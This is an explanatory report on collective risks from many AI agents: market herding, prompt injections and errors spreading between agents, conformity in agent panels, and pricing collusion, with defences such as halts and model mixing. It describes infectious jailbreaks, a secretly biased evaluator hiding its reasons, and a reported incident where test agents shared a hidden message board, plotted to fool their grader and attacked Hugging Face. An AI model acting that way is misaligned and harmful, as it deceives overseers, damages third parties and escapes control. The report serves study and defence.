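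Breeden did not claim to have evidence that agents were already herding. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations to find out which design features might cause agents to herd. Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, a Reuters report on the speech, Seers described this as a possible change of approach after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

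Seven Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the chairman of the SEC on 23 June 2026 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They warned that agents trained on similar data, or responding similarly to market signals, might make correlated trades and amplify stress in the market. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July, including whether the SEC had evaluated the risk of herding and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information or social media rumours.

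Most of the other questions concerned investor protection and legal responsibility. Some brokers state in their terms that they do not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect. If those agents all sold on a false headline, it is unclear whether the broker, the AI developer or the customer would be responsible for the result.

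## How do errors and instructions spread from agent to agent?

The AI traders in those simulated markets influenced one another only through prices. Many agents also send each other messages, read shared memory files or discuss decisions before making them. One agent's mistake, or an instruction planted by an attacker, can then pass directly to the next agent.

### When one agent affects more than one other

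Epidemiologists describe a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people that one infected person goes on to infect. It is the same quantity as the branching ratio of a market cascade. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, apply it to agents. If all the agents are alike, then

R = number of agents that one affected agent reaches × chance that each of them adopts the error

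The first factor counts only the agents reached before the affected agent corrects itself or someone resets it. If it reaches eight others, and each has a 10% chance of adopting the error and passing it on, R is 0.8 and a chain affects five agents on average. If the chance is 20%, R is 1.6 and the error can spread through much of the group, although it may still die out early by luck.

A forum that every agent reads makes the first factor very large, because each post reaches all the other agents. Wang and Saxena combined this reach with measured success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Even the most resistant model they compared would exceed the threshold on a forum of more than ten agents, which implies that roughly one attempt in ten succeeds against it. Making the forum ten times larger would cancel out the benefit of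 making agents ten times more resistant.

Wang and Saxena also point out that harm can spread without infecting other agents. Agents that are working correctly may repeat a false claim that a compromised agent posted. Training each agent to ignore hidden instructions doesn't prevent this, because the claim looks like ordinary information.

### Infectious prompts

*Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues that Wu and colleagues cite, describes an early example called an "infectious jailbreak." A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. This one spread from agent to agent in a simulated population, so an attacker needed to reach only one agent directly.

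More recent estimates of R vary widely. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which studies attacks that spread between agents' memories, measured an R of 1.66 across the models it tested, with a few agents doing most of the spreading. R later fell below 1 as the attack ran out of uninfected agents. If agents meet at random, this happens once about 40% have been infected, since 1.66 × 0.6 is just under 1.

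*AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R between 21 and 32, assuming that every agent has five contacts per round and that people clean up only 5% of infected agents per round, so an infection lasts about 20 rounds. If people cleaned up half of the infected agents each round, the same formula would give an R of roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Much of the difference between the two papers may therefore come from how long an infected agent stays active. Even with the faster clean-up, 37% to 58% of agents are projected to be infected in the long run.

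Some evidence also comes from agents outside simulations. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email, a chat server and memory files they could edit, and twenty researchers tried to find their weaknesses. The researchers saw unsafe practices pass from one agent to another. Their aim was to document cases rather than measure their frequency, and their setup did not follow the software's own security advice.

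### Why identical agents spread an error further

Suppose each affected agent reaches six others, and a message works half the time on one model but never on any other. If every agent runs the vulnerable model, R is 3. If the agents are split evenly among four models and meet at random, only 1.5 of those six contacts are vulnerable on average, so R is 0.75 and the message dies out. The resistant agents protect the vulnerable ones, much as vaccinated people protect their neighbours.

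As in a market cascade, accidental errors spread less often among identical agents, but they reach more agents when they do. If only one of the four models would pass on a given error, and it is equally likely to be any of them, the error has a 75% chance of not spreading at all in a group that runs a single model. But an attacker who knows which model the group runs can choose a message that works on it.

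Mixing models helps only if a message that works on one tends to fail on the others. Wu and colleagues' main experiment gives some reason to doubt that such messages do tend to fail.

### Starting a harmful plan and continuing one

An agent that almost never comes up with a harmful plan may still continue one it inherits. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 office and technical tasks, such as releasing software or handling a refund, in which the agent could take a prohibited action. They presented each task as an ordinary job, as a direct request for the prohibited action, and as unfinished work. In the unfinished version, a modified Qwen model that rarely refuses requests had already examined the case and prepared the prohibited action. The tested agent received this history and the instruction "Continue".

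The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Ordinary job | Direct request | Inherited plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The last two columns are the fairest to compare because the ordinary job contains no harmful goal. Inheriting the plan made a large difference to DeepSeek and both GLM models. Qwen nearly always complied anyway, so its 5-point increase means little. The samples are small, with one run per task, and a model that did no harm in 20 ordinary jobs could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%.

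Qwen generated all the inherited plans, but they also worked on models from other companies. Running several models would have slowed the plans' spread but might not have stopped it.

A finished action seemed to have more influence than a long argument. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where the cut left a complete action ready to execute, and in none of the 38 runs where the cut came in the middle of the reasoning or other text.

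These percentages can't go directly into the formula for R. The experiment presented the history to each agent as its own earlier work, which probably carries more weight than a stranger's message. It also stopped after one step, so it didn't test whether the agents would pass the plan on.

Whether an agent starts a plan or continues one still matters in large groups. If an agent goes wrong by itself once in 10,000 decisions, a group that makes 10,000 decisions has about a 63% chance of at least one failure. Making such failures rarer delays the first one but doesn't change how far it spreads.

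### Panels that talk themselves into agreement

Errors can also spread through ordinary discussion. Ganesh and colleagues studied panels of agents that scored something, saw one another's scores and reasons, and scored it again, for five rounds. They measured three changes from round to round:

- Conformity means that the agents' scores move closer together, so their variance falls.
- Polarization means that the average score moves closer to one end of the scale.
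- Inertia means that the average score changes less than it did in the previous round.

Suppose four agents score a program from 1 to 5. Their scores start at 2, 3, 4 and 5, move to 3, 4, 4 and 5, and end at 4, 4, 4 and 5. The scores show conformity because they move closer together, and polarization because their average rises towards 5, from 3.5 to 4 and then 4.25. They also show inertia because the second rise is half as large as the first.

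In most panels, the variance fell to about half its starting value or less. The average drifted towards an end of the scale by up to half a point, and its last change was less than about a fifth of its first. A panel working out the correct answer could show the same three trends, so they are harmful only if the agents settle on something wrong. Ganesh and colleagues looked for such harm in three applications.

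The first was writing code. One agent wrote programs and four others reviewed them for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The 280 tasks were partial programs designed to elicit insecure code, and an automatic scanner checked the results. Overall, discussion cut the rate of security flaws by up to 50%. But some types of flaw became more common in the code reviewers considered ready to use. One was unsafe redirection, which can let an attacker send a website's visitors to another site. Part of the increase came from reviewers giving higher scores, which let more flawed code through. Several of these blind spots appeared in different models, so an attacker might find the same weakness in unrelated companies' software.

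In the hiring experiment, four evaluators running the same model scored 200 résumés, each in 40 versions. The versions differed only in details such as hobbies, languages and volunteering that hinted at the applicant's gender and ethnicity. The researchers gave one evaluator secret instructions to favour some groups, hide the reason and write with confidence, then removed the instructions after two rounds. By then the other evaluators' scores had also become biased, and they stayed biased in the remaining rounds.

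Ganesh and colleagues also varied the timing of the bias with one model. The bias changed the final scores much more when it entered early, before inertia set in, and more of its effect remained when it lasted longer. That model showed the strongest conformity, polarization and inertia, so others may recover more easily.

Removing the biased instructions may not have removed the evaluator's earlier comments. The panel's shared record combined everyone's comments, so the other members may have kept reading the biased ones. If so, the bias persisted partly because of the record, and deleting those comments might have helped.

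The third application was peer review of 1,950 papers submitted to a 2025 machine learning conference. Three agents reviewed each paper, a fourth summarised the discussion and a fifth replied as the author. The gap between the average scores of different research areas widened from round to round, and every model tended to favour the same areas. Some areas may have had better papers, and discussion could have made that clearer. The widening gap is therefore weaker evidence of harm than the hiring result, where the researchers knew the versions of a résumé were equally good. Mixing models did not solve the problem in any of the three applications.

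Huang and colleagues found that a majority could win over a group even when the moderator initially opposed the majority's view. Agents also abandoned plans that met the required standards when an agent presented as an authority preferred something else. In both cases, who held a view influenced the agents more than the evidence for it. An attacker could exploit this by faking a majority.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

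In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test in which tens of thousands of agents tried to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no outside attacker had told them to.

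The messages were mostly about ways to cheat on the test. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they shared ideas for fooling the program they expected to score them. They also assigned one another work, and of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The attack grew out of the effort to cheat, because the agents hoped to learn how the scoring worked.

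METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. That share can't be generalised to the tens of thousands of agents in the test, because these 533 had already found the board and stayed on it. Some may also have taken part only briefly. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warned that those agents made mistakes.

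The agents were already similar before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of them were copies of one OpenAI research model, and nearly all had tasks from the same test. OpenAI may also have trained them to cooperate with other agents in some situations. Agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that started the main board did not know about it, so similar agents facing the same obstacle had evidently come up with the same idea independently.

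A shared tendency to cheat can explain why so many agents were looking for a way around the test, but the messages between them best explain why they converged on one company within hours. One agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them. The next day, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after an agent confirmed a way into the company's systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join.

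The agents' similarity probably made their messages more effective too. METR noticed that agents understood very short messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, and suggested that they already shared this context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

### Telling contagion from agents that think alike

A rising curve does not prove contagion. If a thousand identical agents work separately on the same puzzle, some will find a trick in the first hour, many more in the second and the rest later, and the graph may look just like that of an epidemic. The number of agents on the Hugging Face board grew partly because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

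Investigators first need to know whether supposedly separate agents could communicate. Wu and colleagues checked several publicly available test setups by creating random markers in one agent's workspace and trying to read them from another. In one setup, they could read all three markers even though the workspaces were supposed to be separate. In another, the network settings blocked the attempt. Such a test can show that a channel exists, but not whether agents would find it or act on what they read there.

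The best way to separate the effect of communication from the effect of similarity would be to run many groups of agents with the same model and tasks, and give only some groups a message board. If 30% of agents cheated without a board and 75% cheated with one, similarity would account for 30 percentage points and communication for the other 45. The comparison has to be between whole groups because an agent that reads a message can influence others in its group that haven't read it. METR's records don't allow this comparison, since they cover only agents that used the board.

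Researchers would also need to track what each agent read, when it read it and what it did next, as Wu and colleagues recommend. An arbitrary detail in the first bad plan, such as a meaningless code word, would make copying easy to recognise, because agents are very unlikely to invent the same word independently. Evidence of an epidemic would require the word to pass from the first agent to a second, and from the second to others that had never seen the original message.

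The hiring experiment meets part of this standard. All four evaluators ran the same model, but only one had the biased instructions, so the bias in the other three must have come from what that one wrote. The experiment doesn't show whether those three would have carried the bias into a new panel.

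## Do diversity, randomness and automatic halts prevent these failures?

A false headline can crash a market of AI traders only if many of them believe it, react in the same way, and send more orders at once than other traders can absorb. Defenders can target any of these conditions. Source checks make agents less likely to believe the headline. Mixing models and randomising choices make them act less alike. Smaller orders, staggered timing and automatic halts limit how much they can do at once. Charging agents for the crowding they cause can also reduce congestion.

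### What mixing models can gain

Suppose a large group contains equal numbers of agents from each of k model families. Two agents picked at random come from the same family with probability 1/k, so the average pairwise correlation is:

average ρ = ρ(same family)/k + ρ(different families) × (1 − 1/k)

In the prediction-market study by Begin and colleagues, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. If traders' orders were as closely correlated, mixing models would have the following effect.

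| Model families | Average correlation | Effective number of agents | Typical imbalance of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 79% |
| No limit | 0.40 | 2.5 | 77% |

Using four model families instead of one reduces the typical gap between buying and selling by only 17%, and adding more families hardly helps. The gain depends on which models are combined. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models. At a correlation of 0.38, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent agents, and at 0.65 to at most 1.5.

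Mixing models can't remove the similarity that comes from agents' shared circumstances. In the market that Ross and colleagues simulated, the main one was that all agents started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time whichever model they ran. Different starting positions might help, but they don't protect against a headline that makes everyone want to sell. When Wang and Saxena varied the size of agents' holdings, the fake headline still crashed the market in every run with 200 agents.

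Mixing models helps most when they disagree about what to do. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the mix of three models that failed against the headline did reduce the damage from a crash resembling the one in 2010. The price fell 12.8%, compared with 17.3% when every agent ran DeepSeek, because a third of the mixed group ran Luna, which doesn't sell just because the price is falling.

### Different names, similar mistakes

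Ganesh and colleagues tested panels of agents that mixed different models. For the coding task, one model wrote the programs and another reviewed them, and they tried all six such pairings of three models. For hiring, they gave each of the four evaluators a different model and rotated which one had the biased instructions. Certain security flaws still became more common, and the bias still spread.

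They also ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds. The scores and the code varied from run to run, but the blind spots and biases remained. The variance formula predicts this for errors that agents share. Mixing didn't eliminate the failures, though it may have made some of them smaller. The agents read one another's comments, so the findings may not apply to agents that decide separately.

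Using models from different families does not reliably prevent them from making the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, a Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge had the most similar errors of any two different models, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Pairing a reluctant model with a decisive one did help. The comparison covered only six set-ups and two judges, but it agrees with the finding by Kim and colleagues that accurate models share errors across companies.

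A buyer should therefore measure how often two models fail together before paying for both. Tieman and Markou's compression method may be an easy first check, since it predicted shared failure from the models' writing alone.

Other research is more favourable to mixing models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that mixed groups beat groups made up only of the best single model on a logic benchmark. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixing models restored variety in brainstorming groups where some members had authority over others, though that test covered only five topics. Neither study measured whether an attacker could make a mixed group fail together.

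The largest gain came from pairing a program written by a language model with one written by a person. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) studied two-program systems that fail only if both programs fail. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 uses. If the failures were independent, a pair would fail 10,000 times less often than a single program. On one programming problem, random pairs from a pool of human-written and model-written programs failed about 560 times less often, while pairs with one of each failed about 6,300 times less often. The programs were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from how the researchers paired them.

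*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends something similar for investment, combining several language models with conventional optimisation programs. It warns that 21 agents running one model could amount to "a single hidden bet", but it doesn't test whether the combination prevents this.

Diversity can lower quality if the added models are weaker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the majority vote of 15 models scored below the best single model. Diversity can also introduce new failures. Wang and Saxena gave agents five investor personalities, such as a retiree or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this cut crashes after the headline from 93% of runs to 4%, because the long-term investors held their shares. With 400 agents, every run still crashed. Luna agents had previously ignored falling prices, but the new "momentum traders" among them sold when prices fell.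 An ordinary selling program that had never crashed a market of 400 Luna agents now crashed it every time.

### Random choices and staggered orders

To avoid overloading a limited resource, each agent can decide at random whether to use it. In Johnson's study, the randomly choosing agents that did best under scarcity used a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, but this still causes many overloads. If seven cars share two chargers and each tries to charge with probability 2/7, more than two will try in about 32% of rounds. Halving the probability to 1/7 reduces this to about 7%, but then on average only one car tries to charge and half the capacity goes unused.

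A booking system would avoid this trade-off if every car could reach it. Randomness is more useful without a coordinator, but each agent then needs its own source of random numbers, as the experiment with two servers showed.

Random timing can also protect a market by slowing the selling. In Wang and Saxena's market, the price falls by roughly one dollar for every 80 shares sold per second. To keep the fall below 5%, the agents must sell fewer than 400 shares a second in total. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each would need at least five minutes to sell everything, and 800 agents would need at least ten.

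This explains why splitting each sale into four orders protected the simulated market from 200 agents but not from 400. If the sales are spread evenly over a four-minute cycle, 200 agents sell 250 shares a second and 400 agents sell 500. No agent knows how many others are selling, so it can't work out how slowly it should sell. A broker or exchange that sees all the orders has a better chance of working that out.

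### Charging for the delay that others suffer

Congestion charges give each agent a reason to avoid the crowd. Suppose 40 agents each route a van to the same depot. The ring road always takes 40 minutes. The tunnel trip takes as many minutes as there are vans using it, so with ten vans, each trip takes ten minutes. Without a charge, all 40 vans use the tunnel because it is never slower than the ring road, and every trip takes 40 minutes.

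If only 20 vans used the tunnel, their trips would take 20 minutes and the average across all the vans would be 30. But a van on the ring road could switch to the tunnel and arrive in 21 minutes, so the arrangement would not last. That van's route choice doesn't account for the extra minute it adds to each of the other 20 trips.

A congestion charge makes each van pay for the delay it causes the others. With 20 vans in the tunnel, the trip takes 20 minutes and each van delays 19 others by a minute, so the charge is worth 19 minutes. The trip and the charge together are equivalent to 39 minutes, slightly less than the ring road takes. A 21st van would travel for 21 minutes and be charged for another 20, a total of 41, so it stays out and exactly 20 vans use the tunnel.

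Difference rewards achieve the same thing by changing how an agent is scored. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) gives the formula:

D = G(everyone) − G(everyone except this agent)

G is the score for the whole group, here the negative of total travel time. Travel time in the tunnel totals 20 × 20 = 400 minutes with 20 vans and 19 × 19 = 361 minutes with 19. The 20th van therefore adds 39 minutes and scores −39. It would score −40 on the ring road, so it picks the tunnel. A 21st van would score −41 in the tunnel, so it picks the ring road.

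Scoring every agent by the group's total would also align it with the group, but the agent would struggle to learn from that score. One van's choice changes the total by a few minutes, while the other 39 may change it by hundreds. Subtracting what the total would have been without that van removes most of this noise, as *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explained. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer introduced this score and called it "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

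It also reduces how much each agent has to know. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) notes that rewarding every router in a large network by the group's score would require telling each one the throughput of the whole network. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that in a simple congestion problem, the terms for every resource except the one the agent chose cancel out of the subtraction. A van that chose the tunnel therefore needs to know only how many vans are in it.

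Crediting each agent for its contribution still requires knowing what would have happened without that agent. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves that this can't be worked out from results alone. Suppose two agents each flip a coin, and the group scores a point if one particular coin lands heads. The scores look the same whichever coin counts, so they can't be used to tell which agent deserves the credit. The scorer also has to know how the system uses each action.

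Difference rewards suit agents that one organisation trains together. Agents with different owners have no reason to adopt these rewards, but a charge can still influence such agents because the people or firms they act for must pay it. For example, a cancellation fee could stop assistants from booking every restaurant in town. But agents must see the charge before they commit. A toll that updates only after the rush has started won't stop agents that a false message has already sent into the tunnel.

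### Why the exchange's pause never started

Exchanges already guard against sudden falls with circuit breakers, rules that halt activity automatically when a set limit is crossed. Under the US Limit Up-Limit Down rule, a large company's share price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

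Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market, and it never paused trading in the 300 runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. For example, if the price stays at $100 for a minute and then falls steadily to $92 over four minutes, the average is $96.80 and the limit, 5% below that, is $91.96, so the 8% fall doesn't trigger a pause. In the simulation with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% with the rule and about 9.6% without it.

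The pause did start about twice per run in the faster crash that resembled the one in 2010. It reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall without any AI agents. Each pause only delayed the agents' sales, because their orders waited in a queue.

### Halts and limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena also tested two controls that act on the agents rather than the whole market. An automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and a separate cap limits how many shares it can hold. Both controls use the broker's prices and bypass the language model, so a false report can't make the agent override them. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

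| Control | Fake headline | Ordinary selling program | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt works because the first few sales trigger it before most of the orders arrive. It is so sensitive that, judging by the random noise in this market, a fall of less than 25 cents on a $100 share would trigger it. Loss limits act later, after an agent has lost money, so they stop agents from selling into a falling market but don't always stop the first wave of sales. With loss limits alone, 6% of runs with the headline still crashed.

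A loss limit must make the agent stop trading rather than sell its shares. Many investors protect themselves with a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the price falls to a set level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and their sales pushed still more past theirs, in a cascade with a branching ratio above 1. The automatic halt didn't prevent the cascade in the 2010-like crash, because stop-loss orders bypassed the halt.

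The halt's success depends on other traders continuing to buy. The simulated value traders always did, but many real firms stopped buying on 6 May 2010. If AI agents supplied much of a real market's buying, freezing all of them could make a price fall worse.

The result also depends on nearly every agent having the halt. Wang and Saxena report that 200 unprotected agents are enough to crash the market in about nine runs out of ten, so the market would probably still crash if only half of the 400 agents had the halt. One investor can't solve this by buying a safer agent, but a broker could apply a halt to all its customers' agents.

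Few developers seem to have considered such a halt. None of the papers on the 15 trading-agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed described one that works without waiting for the model. TradingAgents has a team of agents to manage risk, but they decide by discussion. Seven of the 15 designs have published code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its published code contains neither. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders by themselves, so a company that deploys one may add its own limits.

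### When halts do harm

A sensitive halt interrupts normal trading. In an hour with no shock, Wang and Saxena's halt stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. A sensitive halt also gives a saboteur a cheap way to stop trading, by pushing the price down just far enough to trigger it.

Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when a main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Share prices were already falling, so it is hard to measure how much the rule added to the fall, but traders who had seen the first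 closure had good reason to sell early the next time.

The simulated agents couldn't behave this way, because nobody told them about the halt. A language model that has read its exchange's rules might well conclude that it should sell before a halt stops trading. Researchers could test this by adding one sentence about the halt to the agents' instructions.

### Two reports that are really one

Source checks affect whether agents trust a signal. Provenance is a record of where information came from, when it appeared and who vouched for it. Corroboration means finding a second source that reached the same conclusion independently.

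Requiring corroboration stopped the fake headline completely in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but only because they assumed that no second source would repeat it. When the check missed half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Checking only the source would have done little against the real hoaxes they replayed, which came from a hacked news agency account, fake verified accounts and a press release on a genuine news wire. Each appeared to come from a credible source, so a check has to examine the claim as well. None of the 15 papers described both kinds of check.

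A second report is much weaker evidence if it copies the first. Suppose one company in 100 is really under investigation, and a news outlet is 50 times as likely to report an investigation when it is real as when it isn't. After one report, the odds that the company is under investigation are 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 50 again and raises the probability to 96%. If the second outlet simply repeats whatever the first one publishes, the probability stays at 34%, however many other outlets do the same. An agent that counts headlines might still treat ten copies as overwhelming evidence.

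Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that language models are easily swayed by this kind of repetition. They gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent chose four songs to read and could recommend any of them. In one version agents judged alone, while in others they saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

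When agents judged alone, two groups of 720 running the same model gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. When agents saw the recommendation counts, different songs became hits in different groups. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted those of all later agents better than the songs' appeal to independent judges did, for every model. A song might therefore get hundreds of recommendations mostly because a few early agents chose it.

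More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 strayed from independent judgement about as far as people had in an older experiment with real music. That is encouraging, though the people heard the songs and the models only read them. The experiment also concerned taste, where no answer is wrong. Still, it suggests having agents record their own judgement before they see anyone else's, which is an easy precaution.

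Waiting for a second source puts an agent behind its competitors when the news is true. But acting quickly could be worse in Wang and Saxena's market. After the real 8% fall in the company's value, the owners of agents without controls ended up 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held their shares. With the halt and loss limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

### What the rules require

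Regulators already require some of these controls for conventional trading programs. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the European Union, the regulation RTS 6 requires firms that use trading algorithms to check orders before sending them and to have a "kill" function that can cancel all unexecuted orders.

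These rules are better at stopping a single faulty program than hundreds of similar agents. An order to sell 300 shares that a customer already owns would pass almost any credit check, and so would 399 similar orders from other customers. The danger is the combined volume of sales, which a limit on each account doesn't measure. A kill switch could help, but someone has to notice the pattern and trigger the switch within minutes, and many firms may not be ready to do so. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

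Officials were still asking questions about agents in the summer of 2026, and neither Breeden's speech nor the House Democrats' letter to the SEC created new duties for brokers or developers.

Who could halt the agents depends on where they operate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. A company can stop all the agents in its own system. On a shared platform, such as an exchange, several organisations have to agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, so a halt would require many separate owners and infrastructure providers to act together. The report describes these gaps for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

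## How can AI agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

Tacit collusion is when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. It can happen without any agent malfunctioning. A circuit breaker can stop a crash because it responds to sudden price moves, but it doesn't help when prices are steady and too high.

### How the threat of a price war works

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road and set their prices every morning. The table shows one station's daily profit, in hundreds of dollars.

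| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| This station charges the high price | 12 | 4 |
| This station charges the low price | 18 | 8 |

On any single day, the stations face the same dilemma as in the restaurant bookings. Both charge the low price and earn 8, although they would both earn 12 at the high price. But unlike in the restaurant bookings, the stations compete again the next day.

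Suppose each station charges the high price until somebody undercuts, then charges the low price forever. Economists call this rule a grim trigger. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of tomorrow's profit, somewhere between 0 and 1. A station that keeps the high price earns 12 + 12δ + 12δ² and so on, which adds up to 12/(1−δ). A station that undercuts earns 18 today and 8 on every later day. Keeping the high price is at least as good if

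12/(1−δ) ≥ 18 + 8δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 12 ≥ 18 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.6. The general condition is:

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit)

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two sellers that can each choose a high or a competitive price. Both sellers have to be patient enough, since one that isn't will undercut the other. The paper also covers the case where a seller may not notice that its rival has cut its price. If the seller notices the cut with probability ρ, the condition for the two stations becomes δ ≥ 6/(6 + 4ρ), so a 50% chance of detection raises the required δ from 0.6 to 0.75.

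Having more sellers also makes undercutting more tempting. If n sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest takes every customer, a seller that colludes gets 1/n of the profit each day, while one that undercuts gets almost all of it for one day. Collusion then requires a δ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

Real businesses that change prices daily easily pass these tests because, at an interest rate of 10% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 99.97 cents today. But charging the low price every day is also an equilibrium, however patient the stations are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory shows which outcomes can last but doesn't predict which one the sellers will reach. If the stations can't talk, a station that raises its price has to guess whether the other will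 follow. Researchers have had to run experiments to find out whether software can reach high prices despite this uncertainty.

### Learning by trial and error

The best-known early experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used two Q-learning algorithms in a simulated market for two similar products that each cost $1 to make. Ordinary competition would give a price of about $1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about $1.92.

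Each algorithm knew only the prices from the previous period. For every combination of those prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. In a typical set-up, it updated an estimate like this:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

In this experiment, δ was 0.95. The algorithms tried random prices often at first and then less and less. They typically ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over ordinary competition. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices after a few periods, although nobody had programmed this short price war.

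Critics objected that the learning took far too long. It lasted about 850,000 periods on average, which is 97 years if sellers change prices once an hour. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but that helps only if the simulation resembles the real market and rivals.

Another objection is that the algorithms may not have explored enough to discover that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin showed that poor exploration can produce prices that look collusive, as did den Boer and colleagues. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on whether an algorithm learns what its other possible prices would have earned.

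The punishments are evidence that the algorithms had not merely failed to learn. But the result doesn't hold for learning algorithms in general. Bichler and colleagues tested all 28 pairings of seven algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the pairings had reached roughly competitive prices. One exception was a pair of UCB algorithms, which kept prices near the highest allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't take the rival's price into account directly, so those high prices are hard to explain as a deliberate threat.

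### Language models skip the training

A language model can set prices straight away, so the objection about time doesn't apply. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In the main experiments, the agents ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, and wrote short plans to read later. It was told to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of collusion or of its rival also being software.

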